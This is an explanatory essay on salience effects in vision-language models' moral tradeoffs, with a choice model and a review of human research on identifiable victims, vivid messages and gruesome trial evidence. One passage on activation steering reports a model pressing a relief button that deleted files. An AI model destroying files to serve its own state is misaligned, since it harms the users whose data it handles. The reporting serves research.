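# How vivid depictions of harm affect the tradeoffs that multimodal AI models make

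## What a salience effect is and how it is measured

A salience effect is a change in a choice caused by how strongly one of its features draws attention, regardless of how important that feature is. In *Salience*, a review of the idea in economics, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) call a stimulus salient when it attracts attention "bottom up", meaning automatically and involuntarily, because it contrasts with its surroundings, is surprising, or is prominent. One example is the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more help to a specific, identified victim than to unidentified or statistical victims with the same need. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1968, in a passage quoted in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997). He wrote that strangers will mail in many small donations for a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive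 operation, but few people will pay to prevent a decline in hospital funding that will cause slightly more deaths.

The same question now arises for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text or actions. Developers have proposed using these models for medical triage and driving, where some harms will be visible on camera and others will be described only in text. Testing whether a model gives more weight to the visible harms requires care, because the image and the text may differ in other ways that affect its choice.

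### One choice shown three ways

An aid agent, human or machine, has money to divide between two towns after an earthquake. Town B's report is always plain. It gives the number of people who will die without treatment and says that the money would save them. Town A's report comes in three versions. The first is as plain as town B's. The second adds the story of Leila, a nine-year-old who lay under a collapsed school for two days and now waits for surgery. The third adds a photograph of a child on a stretcher instead. Every version states the same number of people in danger.

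If the agent sends more to town A after reading about Leila or seeing the stretcher, the presentation affected how it divided the money. But the presentation changed in several ways at once, so this result doesn't show which change was responsible.

Vividness is how concrete, detailed and sensory a depiction is, with the stated facts held fixed. Psychologists mostly use a broader definition from Nisbett and Ross, in which vivid information is emotionally interesting, concrete and imagery-provoking, and close to the audience in sense, time or space (quoted in Blondé and Girandola's 2016 meta-analysis of vivid messages, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). "Emotionally interesting" builds part of the effect into the definition, since a depiction that stirred no emotion in anyone would not count as vivid. Experimenters have also varied vividness in different ways, by adding pictures,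 swapping abstract words for concrete ones, or replacing statistics with a narrative. A narrative usually brings in a particular person, so it changes more than vividness.

Identifiability is whether the victim is a specific person. It is hard to vary alone, because even a first name tells the reader something about the victim's sex or background, and the reader may respond to that. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem. Students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew the recipient's number from a bag before deciding how much to give, others afterwards, and nobody learned who the recipient was. Drawing the number first therefore identified the recipient without adding any vivid detail. A photograph of an anonymous crowd outside a ruined hospital is close to the opposite case, because it is vivid but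 doesn't single out a victim.

Leila's story is also about only one person, and the number of victims separately affects how people respond. The singularity effect is the finding that identifying victims increases help for one victim but not for a group. In psychic numbing, concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, or falls as the number rises. An experiment that compares one photographed child with a famine affecting millions combines all of these effects.

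Jenni and Loewenstein list other differences that often accompany identification. An identified victim is usually certain to die without help, while statistical victims face only a risk of death. People usually decide whether to help an identified victim after the accident, but decide about statistical victims beforehand. An identified victim is also the entire group at risk, which matters because people respond more to proportions than to absolute numbers. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) gives the example that ten deaths cause far more concern in a community of 200 than in a large population. The two towns therefore need equal populations, and their reports need the same wording on certainty and timing.

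### Added facts and added force

A picture can justifiably change an agent's choice by adding relevant information. If the report mentions only "injuries" and the photograph shows a crushed leg, the photograph shows how bad the injury is, and the agent should respond to that. A test for salience needs a picture that makes the harm more vivid without adding relevant facts, so the text must already state every relevant fact the picture shows.

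Salience effects are easy to mismeasure, even without pictures, because a longer description can also add information. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms and used the choices to estimate the value of each amenity. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a value of HK$1,874 for access to the hotel club, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of human guests. The prompt described the club at unusual length, so Reusens and colleagues cut the words about breakfast and evening cocktails, and the value fell to HK$864. They took this as a sign that sellers could sway a model by describing a feature at length. That may be right, but the cut also removed information about what the club offers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to salience.

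The standard precaution with images is a caption control, a test condition that replaces the image with a written description of it. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents each moral dilemma as a short text, as a long caption that the model itself writes from the picture, and as the picture. The paper attributes a gap between text and caption to the extra detail, and a gap between caption and picture to visual processing. The control depends on how well the caption matches the picture. If the model leaves the blood out of its description, it is unclear whether the caption has lost a fact or some vividness.

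An integral image shows the harm that the agent is weighing, as the stretcher does. An incidental image, such as a photograph of a wrecked car beside a question about earthquake aid, contains no facts relevant to the choice, so any change it causes in the agent's answer is hard to defend as learning from the image.

### The choice model

To put numbers on all this, let the agent send the whole sum to one town, and write the chance that it picks town A as

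logit P(save A) = a + b ln(N_A/N_B) + gV

The left side is the log odds of choosing A. If P is the probability of choosing A, the odds are P/(1 − P), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives log odds of 0, 75% gives odds of three to one and log odds of about 1.1, and 25% gives log odds of about −1.1. Log odds can take any value, unlike probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1, so influences on a choice can be added together.

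N_A and N_B are the numbers of people the money would save in towns A and B. When they are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, so they don't affect the choice. The coefficient b is number sensitivity, or how steeply choices respond to the number of people helped or harmed. At b = 1, doubling the people in town A doubles the odds of choosing it. At b = 0 the agent ignores numbers, and at a very high b it nearly always saves the larger group.

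The logarithm is an assumption, but it has some support. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values implicit in language models' choices, reports that a logarithmic curve often fits very well when models compare different quantities of the same good. The curve builds in a mild form of psychic numbing, because going from one victim to two changes the choice as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Modeling concern that falls as the number of victims rises would require a different curve.

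V is +1 if the report shows town A's harm vividly and town B's plainly, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if it shows both the same way. The coefficient g is the weight that vividness adds, in log odds.

The remaining term, a, captures any preference for town A that has nothing to do with people or pictures, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first. This is a nuisance with human subjects, but with language models it can outweigh every other effect. In the hotel experiment, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the room labelled A by odds of about seven to one when the rooms were otherwise identical, and several smaller models picked the first option whatever was in it. Researchers can correct for this by swapping the positions and averaging the results. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a thorough version of this method, in which each model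 was shown every pair of items in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels on the options.

The exchange rate is how many plainly described victims a chooser treats as equal to one vividly shown victim. It follows from asking when the agent is indifferent, which is when the log odds are zero. With both reports plain, V = 0, and indifference requires

N_B/N_A = exp(a/b)

With town A's harm shown vividly, V = 1, and it requires

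N_B/N_A = exp((a + g)/b)

Dividing the lower expression by the upper one gives the number of plain victims it takes to offset the vividness of one:

exchange rate = exp(g/b)

The rate does not depend on the side preference a. A rate of 1 means that vividness has no effect, and a rate of 3 means that one photographed victim counts for as much as three described in a sentence. Economists do the same when they divide the coefficient on a sea view by the coefficient on price. *Utility Engineering* derived rates between nationalities from its fitted curves and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model's answer to a direct question might well contradict this preference.

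### Two distortions

Vividness can distort the choice between the towns in two ways, and they call for different tests.

One form of salience effect is extra weight on the vivid side, which makes g greater than zero. The agent still responds to numbers, and a large enough difference between them will outweigh the photograph.

The other is lost number sensitivity, a fall in b. This can happen even when the pictures favour neither town. If both reports come with photographs, V = 0 and g has no role, but the agent may still respond less to the number of people at stake. Detecting this requires estimating b separately from choices where both reports are plain and from choices where both are vivid. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is of this type because its pictures show everyone involved. In text, LLaMA-3.2-90B, a model from 2024, chose to act in about 10% of cases when acting would save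 one life for every ten lost, and in about 60% when it would save ten for every one lost. When the same dilemmas were shown as pictures, it acted in 30% to 35% of cases across this range. Using the equation above, these figures give a b of roughly 0.57 in text and at most 0.05 in pictures.

The exchange rate, exp(g/b), depends on both g and b, so the rate alone can't show which of them a picture has changed. A picture that halves b and leaves g unchanged will square the rate. Anyone looking only at the rate would conclude that the model was giving the photographed victim more weight, when it was actually giving less weight to the numbers. As b approaches zero, the rate goes to infinity and is no longer very informative. A useful study therefore reports g and b as well as the rate.

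Noise can also lower b. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fit models of this family to language models' choices in cooperation games. They point out that the overall scale of the weights is confounded with the precision of the decisions. If an agent becomes more erratic, b and g shrink in the same proportion and its exchange rate stays the same. If b falls but g does not, the agent has become less sensitive to numbers in particular. Abels and colleagues also allow for lapses, a fixed share of choices that the agent makes at random whatever the stakes. Leaving lapses out makes a response curve look flatter than the underlying preferences are. Repeating identical questions helps to estimate the noise, and they gave each model 100 scenarios from each game ten times. Noise alone does not seem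 to fully explain LLaMA-3.2-90B's flat line, because purely random choices would have put it at 50%, not at a third.

Salience-invariance means that choices do not change when the only difference is how vividly a harm is depicted. In the model's terms, g is zero, and a and b are the same for plain and vivid reports. Checking g alone is not enough, because an agent could favor neither town and still stop taking the numbers into account once the photographs appear.

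The property is a modest requirement, since an agent that always ignores the number of victims satisfies it. It also does not settle whether there is a special duty to rescue identified people, a question on which Jenni and Loewenstein find scholars divided. Favouring victims merely because one has seen more of them is harder to defend because, as Jenni and Loewenstein observe, such a policy would let media coverage determine who gets aid.

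### Effect sizes and replications

Many experiments record an amount of money instead of a choice between A and B, and report the result as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their mean. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory study, students gave $3.42 on average when they had already drawn the recipient's number and $2.12 when they had not. The standard deviations were $2.51 and $1.79, which pool to about $2.19, so d is 1.30/2.19, about 0.59. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

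Comparing d between people and models requires caution. In a human experiment, the spread comes largely from some people being more generous than others. If a single model answers the same prompt a thousand times, the spread comes only from the model's own randomness. That spread may be small, in which case a shift of a few cents can produce a large d, so it is worth checking the difference in dollars too.

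In a preregistered replication, researchers publicly file their hypotheses and analysis plan before repeating an earlier experiment, so that they cannot pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. These replications matter especially here because the effect in humans is itself disputed. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a large study of the identifiable victim effect in language models, cites a preregistered replication by Maier and colleagues that found no significant effect on hypothetical donations.

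### How the models take in a choice

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score and draws the next token at random, with higher scores more likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. (Engineers call these scores logits, which is unfortunate, since statisticians use the word for log odds.)

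Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model must answer with the single token A or B, the rule for drawing that token is mathematically identical to the choice model above, the standard economic model of discrete choice. The log odds of A over B equal the difference between their two scores, divided by the temperature. Researchers can read that difference directly from an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are available for inspection. With a closed model, they have to estimate it by asking many times and counting the answers. The identity does not imply that the preferences are stable, and Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position could change the value a model put on it.

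In the usual design, a multimodal model cuts an image into small square patches, a network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and another layer converts those lists into the format of the text tokens. The language model then processes the image and text tokens in one sequence. A photograph may take up hundreds of tokens, compared with one or two for the number of victims.

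Later training also affects how a model answers. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its answers. Comparing the base and tuned versions of a model gives a rough idea of what the tuning did, but Raiyan notes that the versions can differ in other ways. Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Raiyan uses it as a stand-in for deliberate thought in people.

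Finally, some studies examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers as it processes input. Researchers search these for directions, which are patterns that strengthen when, for instance, the text concerns pain. Finding a direction shows only that it accompanies the subject. To test whether it affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing what the model does. In one test in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model steered with a "pain direction" could press a button that offered relief but deleted files. It pressed the button in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described that button first and in 9.4% when the prompt described it second. It never pressed the button under a sham treatment. Steering therefore had an effect, but a large part of it was a shift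 toward whichever option came first, which in the choice model is a change in *a*.

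## Experiments on identified and statistical victims

Schelling drew his contrast between the sick girl and the declining hospitals in an essay on the economics of preventing deaths, and did not test it experimentally. He wrote that a particular person's death brings "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical. Jenni and Loewenstein believed that their study, 29 years later, was the first to test the idea systematically.

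The standard example of an identified victim was Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. We can't tell from her case what moved the donors, because several possible causes were present at once: live television coverage, a victim facing certain death without help, an accident that had already happened, and only one person at risk.

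### Testing the four causes separately

Jenni and Loewenstein varied these features one at a time. In their first study, 127 people in Pittsburgh and Boston read pairs of short scenarios about accidents and other risks. 86 people rated how important it was to act in each scenario separately, and the other 41 compared the two scenarios in each pair side by side.

To test vividness, the scenarios described a road accident in which the victim was either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Among those who rated the two separately, 64 gave them the same score, 13 rated the anonymous victim higher and 8 rated the secretary higher. The proportion of deaths prevented had a much clearer effect. A program that would save 25 lives seemed more important when those were all the deaths at one highway interchange than when they were 25 of the country's 50,000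 traffic deaths. Of the 86 raters, 44 favoured the interchange program and 13 the national one, and the preference persisted when people saw the two side by side.

In the separate ratings, 26 people ranked certain deaths above probable ones and 6 did the reverse, but the side-by-side group split 11 to 8. Contrary to the prediction, raters thought it slightly more important to act before the danger struck than after.

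A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, first tested whether the overall effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital and refusing to pay for something that had a 0.1% chance of saving a life. They felt about 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, when this was a treatment for a child already dying of lead poisoning than when it was a screening program. Vividness again had little effect. Giving a man trapped under a collapsed garage a name, a job and a worried wife did not significantly change support for closing a nearby highway to protect him, and neither did adding a photograph. Proportion mattered again, although the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.06).

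Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the identifiable victim effect might come entirely from proportion, but their participants only rated importance and gave nothing up. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate a well-known 1997 demonstration of the proportion effect, and later researchers cite their attempt as a reason for caution about the effect.

### Identification with nothing added

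Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportion fully explained the effect. Their experiment with numbers drawn from a bag held proportion constant, since every giver faced one recipient who had lost $10. Students who drew the number before deciding were about as likely to give nothing (15.4%) as those who drew it afterwards (18.9%). But 46.1% of those who drew first gave at least half of their money, compared with 18.9% of those who drew afterwards.

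They then tried the same manipulation with a real charity. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for a survey on another subject and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for needy families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other it was about to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the choice had been made, compared with $2.33 when it had not, and 30.5% gave nothing, compared with 43.1%.

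This experiment isolates identification more cleanly than any other in this section. A separate group of 42 students read the two letters and saw no difference in the charity's trustworthiness or the family's need. They also reported no difference in sympathy, so the experiment does not support an emotional explanation.

The experiments were well designed, but the statistical evidence is fairly weak. The p-values were 0.02 in the laboratory and 0.05 in the field. In the laboratory, Small and Loewenstein assigned students to conditions in whole sessions of ten but analysed them as if each had been assigned separately, which tends to overstate how certain a result is.

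### Rokia and the effect of deliberation

*Sympathy and callousness* tested a complete charity appeal rather than this minimal identification. People on a university campus in Pennsylvania earned $5 for an unrelated survey and could put any of it in an envelope for Save the Children. Some read a letter about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, with her picture and a promise that their money would go to her. Others read statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children.

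In the first of four experiments, half of the 121 participants also read a short lesson beforehand. It explained that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics about them, and used Jessica McClure as the example. Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent, but only because donations to Rokia fell by about half. The nine-cent increase for the statistical victims was well within chance.

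Participants may have taken "people give more to identified victims" as a hint that they should give less. To test this, a second experiment with 99 people compared that wording with a lesson saying that people react less to statistics. The wording made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with 159 people, left out the lesson and printed the statistics beside Rokia's story. Donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia's story alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 for both together. Adding the statistics about how many others were hungry made people give less to Rokia.

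In the last experiment, 165 people first either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia. The task made no significant difference to donations for the statistical victims.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for the many. Their evidence about feelings is weaker than their evidence about donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings predicted their donations more closely. The final experiment had no neutral warm-up task, so it can't show whether arithmetic lowered donations to Rokia or thinking about feelings raised them.

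The Rokia comparison also changes many things at once, including how much good a donation seems to do. A $5 donation might help one girl but may seem pointless against three million hungry children. Small and her coauthors acknowledged this possibility but doubted that it could explain why teaching people about identification would change their donations.

### One child against eight

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied the number of victims separately from the identifying details given about them. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same in both cases, and the drug would go to all eight children or none, so a successful appeal would save 100% of the children in either case. Some students learned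 nothing else, while others also got the children's ages, ages and names, or ages, names and photographs. The pictures of single children came from the group portrait, so the same faces appeared in both conditions.

Students were willing to give an average of 83.90 shekels to one fully identified child, compared with 47.17 to one unidentified child. Identification made almost no difference for the group (43.48 against 44.11 shekels). This contrast between a single victim and a group is called the singularity effect. Partial identification had mixed results for a single child. Adding only an age lowered the average to 26.45 shekels, and adding an age and a name raised it to 73.19, but neither differed significantly from the average for an unidentified child.

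A second experiment, with 112 students, found the same interaction between number and identification. Students reported the most distress over a single identified child, and those who reported more distress tended to offer larger donations (a correlation of 0.30). Students' ratings of sympathy and compassion did not follow this pattern.

Those students only imagined donating. In a third experiment, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned, to a charity for children with cancer. They gave 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight. This experiment left out the unidentified children, so it supports a preference for one child over eight but doesn't show that identification caused it.

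In the unidentified conditions, where no child had a name or a face, students offered almost the same amount for eight children as for one. In the choice model's terms, their number sensitivity was close to zero even without identification.

Later researchers varied the number of victims in smaller steps. Västfjäll and colleagues used the term compassion fade for a decline in help as the number of victims grows. In their 2014 experiments, people donated less to help two children than to help one, whether the money was real or hypothetical. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual help. It linked the decline to how good people expected to feel about giving and how much difference they thought they would make. It found no significant effect of group size on empathic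 concern.

The decline is not universal. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports it for environmental causes, but only among people who do not identify as environmentalists. Some recent experiments suggest the opposite effect. The literature review in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) lists one study in which three adults attracted more help than one, and another in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

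### The pooled evidence

In 2016 Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis of 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. The average correlation between identification and helping was r = 0.05, or about d = 0.10, which is half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The average correlation was 0.10 in the 33 comparisons with one identified victim and −0.09 in the eight with an identified group.

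Lee and Feeley's average includes the comparison in which donors had just read the Jessica McClure lesson. That lesson was meant to remove the effect, so including the comparison lowers the average slightly. They also left out Small and Loewenstein's experiments because they did not count the recipients as victims, so neither their average nor any reanalysis of the same data covers identification in its purest form.

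A more serious problem is publication bias. If journals prefer significant results, small studies that find no effect go unpublished, and the average published effect is too high. Lee and Feeley checked for this with a funnel plot, a graph of effect size against precision that becomes lopsided when small null results are missing. They saw no serious asymmetry.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the data with a Bayesian method. It averages over many statistical models, some of which assume selective publication, and gives more weight to the models that predict the data better. Majumder and colleagues report that the reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias and an average effect of r = 0.002 after correcting for it. The Bayes factor was 14.93, so the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect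 as if there was one.

The 95% interval around that estimate, from 0 to 0.004, overstates its precision. Even the largest study in the set, with 12,802 participants, has a margin of error of about ±0.017 on a correlation. The interval is so narrow mainly because the averaging puts most of its weight on models in which the effect is exactly zero. Still, the three highest-powered studies all found correlations close to zero, including 0.004 in the largest.

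### Two failed replications

The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of repeated studies, lists one replication of *Sympathy and callousness* and records it as failed. In that replication, Maier and colleagues found no sign of an identifiable victim effect. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations. The upper limit was 0.3%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.11.

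Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with far more people. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions, about 930 of them in the four original conditions. Participants said how much of $5 they would give. The averages were $2.75 for one identified child and $2.85 for one unidentified child, compared with $2.72 for eight identified children and $2.70 for eight unidentified children. Neither identification nor the number of children had a significant effect, and the two did not interact significantly. The results for distress were similar.

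Maier and colleagues' result might be partly due to their use of hypothetical donations, since the original participants gave up cash. That explanation is weak for Majumder and colleagues' result, because the experiment they copied also used hypothetical money. Real money does not reliably produce the effect either. Their survey of the literature includes a study of singularity that found some evidence of the effect in what Swedish participants said they would give, but none in what they actually gave.

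Inattention among people who fill in online surveys for small payments does not easily explain the lack of an effect. The same participants offered less when the children had Russian names and nationality than when they were American (d = 0.24), so they were paying enough attention to notice a name and respond to it. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated an earlier set of experiments on biases in charitable giving and found several of those biases in a similar online sample. An explanation based on inattention would have to account for why it hides this effect but not the others.

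The complaint about weaker materials is better founded. Majumder and colleagues used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs and replaced an open question about how much to give with a scale that stopped at $5. About 36% of participants chose the maximum in the condition with identified American children, which may have hidden some differences. But a ceiling usually shrinks a difference without removing it, and the average offer of about $2.75 left plenty of room for an increase. If the effect needs one particular set of undistorted photographs, it is much narrower than its reputation suggests.

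A failed replication is stronger evidence against an effect when it follows the original study closely. Maier and colleagues ran a far replication, which tests the same idea with larger changes to the method, so its failure may mean only that the effect has limits. Majumder and colleagues classify theirs as close, which makes its failure harder to attribute to changes in method, although the move from Israeli students to American adults may still have affected the result.

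Other recent work also casts doubt on the effect, some of it by researchers who helped to establish it. Moche and Västfjäll ran three studies in 2021 with 1,508 people from different countries and found no main effect of identifying the victim on any measure. Moche and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the effect depends on context and is much weaker than people had thought.

### How much is left

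The effect sizes from the main experiments show why early readers were impressed and why later ones are less so.

| Experiment | Comparison | People compared | Money | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, second experiment | One identified child, one unidentified | about 54 | Hypothetical | 0.62 |
| *Sympathy and callousness*, first experiment, no lesson | Rokia, statistics | about 60 | Real | about 0.9 |
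| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | Recipient drawn before, after | 76 | Real | 0.59 |
| Kogut and Ritov, third experiment | One identified child, eight identified | 78 | Real | 0.70 |
| Small and Loewenstein, Habitat for Humanity | Family already chosen, not yet chosen | 234 | Real | 0.26 |
| Majumder and colleagues | One identified child, one unidentified | 464 | Hypothetical | −0.05 |

Majumder and colleagues estimated a d of 0.62 for the original experiment. Kogut and Ritov analysed the logarithms of the donations because the amounts were far from normally distributed. The raw amounts would give a d of only about 0.26.

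Every effect above 0.5 comes from a comparison of fewer than 80 people. Estimates from small samples vary widely, and if only the high ones are published, the published effects will be large and later studies will find smaller ones. The table fits this pattern of publication bias, but the six experiments differ in too many other ways for it to prove that this happened.

The new results are still consistent with a small effect. Majumder and colleagues' 95% interval for a single child runs from −0.23 to 0.13, which excludes their estimate of the original effect but not the average d of 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found. An experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A reasonable reading is that giving a victim's name, age and photograph raises donations by a d of between zero and about 0.1. Donations in these experiments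 had a standard deviation of about $2, so the increase would be at most about 20 cents out of five dollars, compared with $1.66 in the original Rokia experiment.

Neither failed replication tested Small and Loewenstein's result for bare identification, and the meta-analysis excluded it. The result rests on two experiments with modest p-values, so it is better to treat it as an open question than as established.

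People's insensitivity to the number of victims has replicated better than the effect of identifying a victim. People offered about as much for one child as for eight in both Kogut and Ritov's unidentified conditions and the large replication. Help clearly does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, but results are mixed on whether it falls as the number grows, an effect called compassion fade.

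Most of these participants saw only one appeal, whereas the agent dividing money between two towns sees both reports. People behave differently when they see both. *Sympathy and callousness* describes a related experiment in which Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to one identified child than to an identified group when they saw only one of the two. When they could give to either or both, they gave the child and the group similar amounts. The closest human comparison for a model choosing between two victims on the same screen is therefore a small preference, or no preference, for the identified one.

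## Experiments on vivid pictures and scenes in people

Names, ages and family details do little to raise donations, but this finding may not apply to pictures of injuries. Researchers have studied vivid depictions mostly in advertising, health campaigns and criminal trials, testing whether a vivid message persuades people more than a plain one.

### The search for a general effect

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the vividness effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola). They thought the results were mixed mainly because experimenters had made messages vivid in too many different and imprecise ways.

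Six years later Taylor and a group led by Rebecca Collins suggested why people believe in the effect anyway. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages didn't change attitudes any more than the plain ones did. So asking people whether a picture would sway a viewer is a poor way to find out whether it does.

Vivid details can also make a message less persuasive. When Frey and Eagly played people a recorded editorial in 1993, those who heard a concrete version agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract one (d = −0.46). Frey and Eagly thought the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) had already proposed a more general explanation, that vivid details bring more related information to mind, which helps the message if that information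 is favourable and hurts it otherwise. These opposite effects could cancel out and leave an average effect near zero.

The 2016 meta-analysis provides more support for an effect of vividness. Across 43 experiments with 7,575 people, vivid messages changed attitudes by an average of d = 0.31 and intentions by d = 0.39. Without the most extreme results, these averages fall to 0.17 and 0.22.

Even these estimates may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the means, and their funnel plots were lopsided. The test for this asymmetry narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. But with so few studies, the test can easily miss a real bias, so results this close to significance point more towards bias than against it.

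The average also combines very different messages. The effect of vividness on attitudes was about 0.41 larger when the topic was positive, and the positive topics were all products or services for sale. Pooling the effect sizes listed for the 15 attitude experiments on negative topics, such as disease, gives only about 0.16, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. All of these experiments measured opinions of a product or a recommendation, and none asked people to weigh one group's loss against another's.

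### Gruesome photographs and verdicts

Jurors in murder trials face something closer to a tradeoff, since they have to weigh the risk of convicting an innocent person against the risk of freeing a killer. These trials are also useful for studying salience effects, because a close-up of a wound usually contains no evidence about who caused it.

In 2006 David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty gave 102 Australian students a summary of a murder trial, along with photographs of the victim's wounds, neutral photographs of the crime scene, or no photographs. *The grim power of grim evidence* (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2007) reports that 41.2% of those who saw the wounds voted to convict, compared with 38.2% of those who saw the neutral photographs and 8.8% of those who saw none. With 34 students in each group, that is 14, 13 and 3 votes to convict. Nearly all of the increase came from showing any photographs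 at all, since the photographs of wounds added only one vote over the neutral ones.

The students also read either a gruesome or a restrained description of the injuries, but their verdicts did not differ between the two. In an experiment published in 2004, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had found that gruesome written evidence raised the conviction rate from 13.9% to 34.4%. But as Wisconsin Law Journal notes, they had also varied the underlying facts, so the jurors may have been responding to differences in the crime itself.

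A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found that gruesome photographs led to slightly more guilty verdicts than neutral photographs did, and that the difference was larger when the comparison group saw no pictures (summarised in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025). An experiment that compares gruesome pictures only with no pictures will therefore overstate the effect of the gore.

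Jessica Salerno came closer to changing vividness alone. In two 2017 experiments with 193 and 354 online participants, she showed some people gruesome photographs in colour and others the same photographs in black and white. Only the colour versions raised the conviction rate. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* reports that the second experiment also varied the strength of the defence evidence, and that people who had seen the colour photographs were less sensitive to it. This lower sensitivity resembles a fall in b, the number sensitivity in the choice model.

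Colour can add a little information to a photograph, such as how much of a stain is blood. But that information has no obvious bearing on who committed the murder, so it is hard to argue that it justifies the extra convictions.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested whether emotion explains the effect of gruesome evidence. They counted 50 people per condition as adequate, and only Salerno's two experiments met that standard. Even with 50 people per condition, an experiment has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size (d) is about 0.56 or more. The largest experiment in the review, with 532 students, is not very informative because its participants did not find the pictures particularly gruesome. Six of the experiments measured disgust, and three of those, including both of Salerno's, found that it helped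 to explain the verdicts.

All nine experiments used mock jurors, who knew their verdicts would not send anyone to prison. Van Doorn and colleagues suspect that gruesome evidence has a stronger emotional impact in a real trial, though discussion among jurors might weaken its effect on the verdict.

In *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, Bandes and Salerno closely link a photograph's added persuasive power to its emotional impact. They argue that whether emotion interferes with deliberation depends on the emotion, how it affects reasoning, and the purpose of the deliberation. Disgust is of little use to a jury deciding whether the defendant was the killer, but an aid agency deciding how much a crushed leg matters might learn something from its reaction to a picture of one.

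### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

The best-known case outside the laboratory is a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015 and whose body washed up on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw the picture on social media. By then the Syrian war had lasted more than four years and killed an estimated 250,000 people, with little public response abroad.

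The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees about a month before the photograph appeared, so its records cover the weeks before and after publication. Donations averaged 34,284 Swedish kronor a day in the week before publication and 1,908,437 in the week after, about 55 times as much. The daily average fell to 404,626 kronor in the second week and was 57,990 by the sixth, which was not significantly different from the level before publication.

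The number of donations rose by a factor of more than 100, even more than the total amount given, so the average gift fell by almost half. Most of the increase came from more people giving. Some of the response lasted. The number of people who signed up to give every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few of the September group had cancelled by January.

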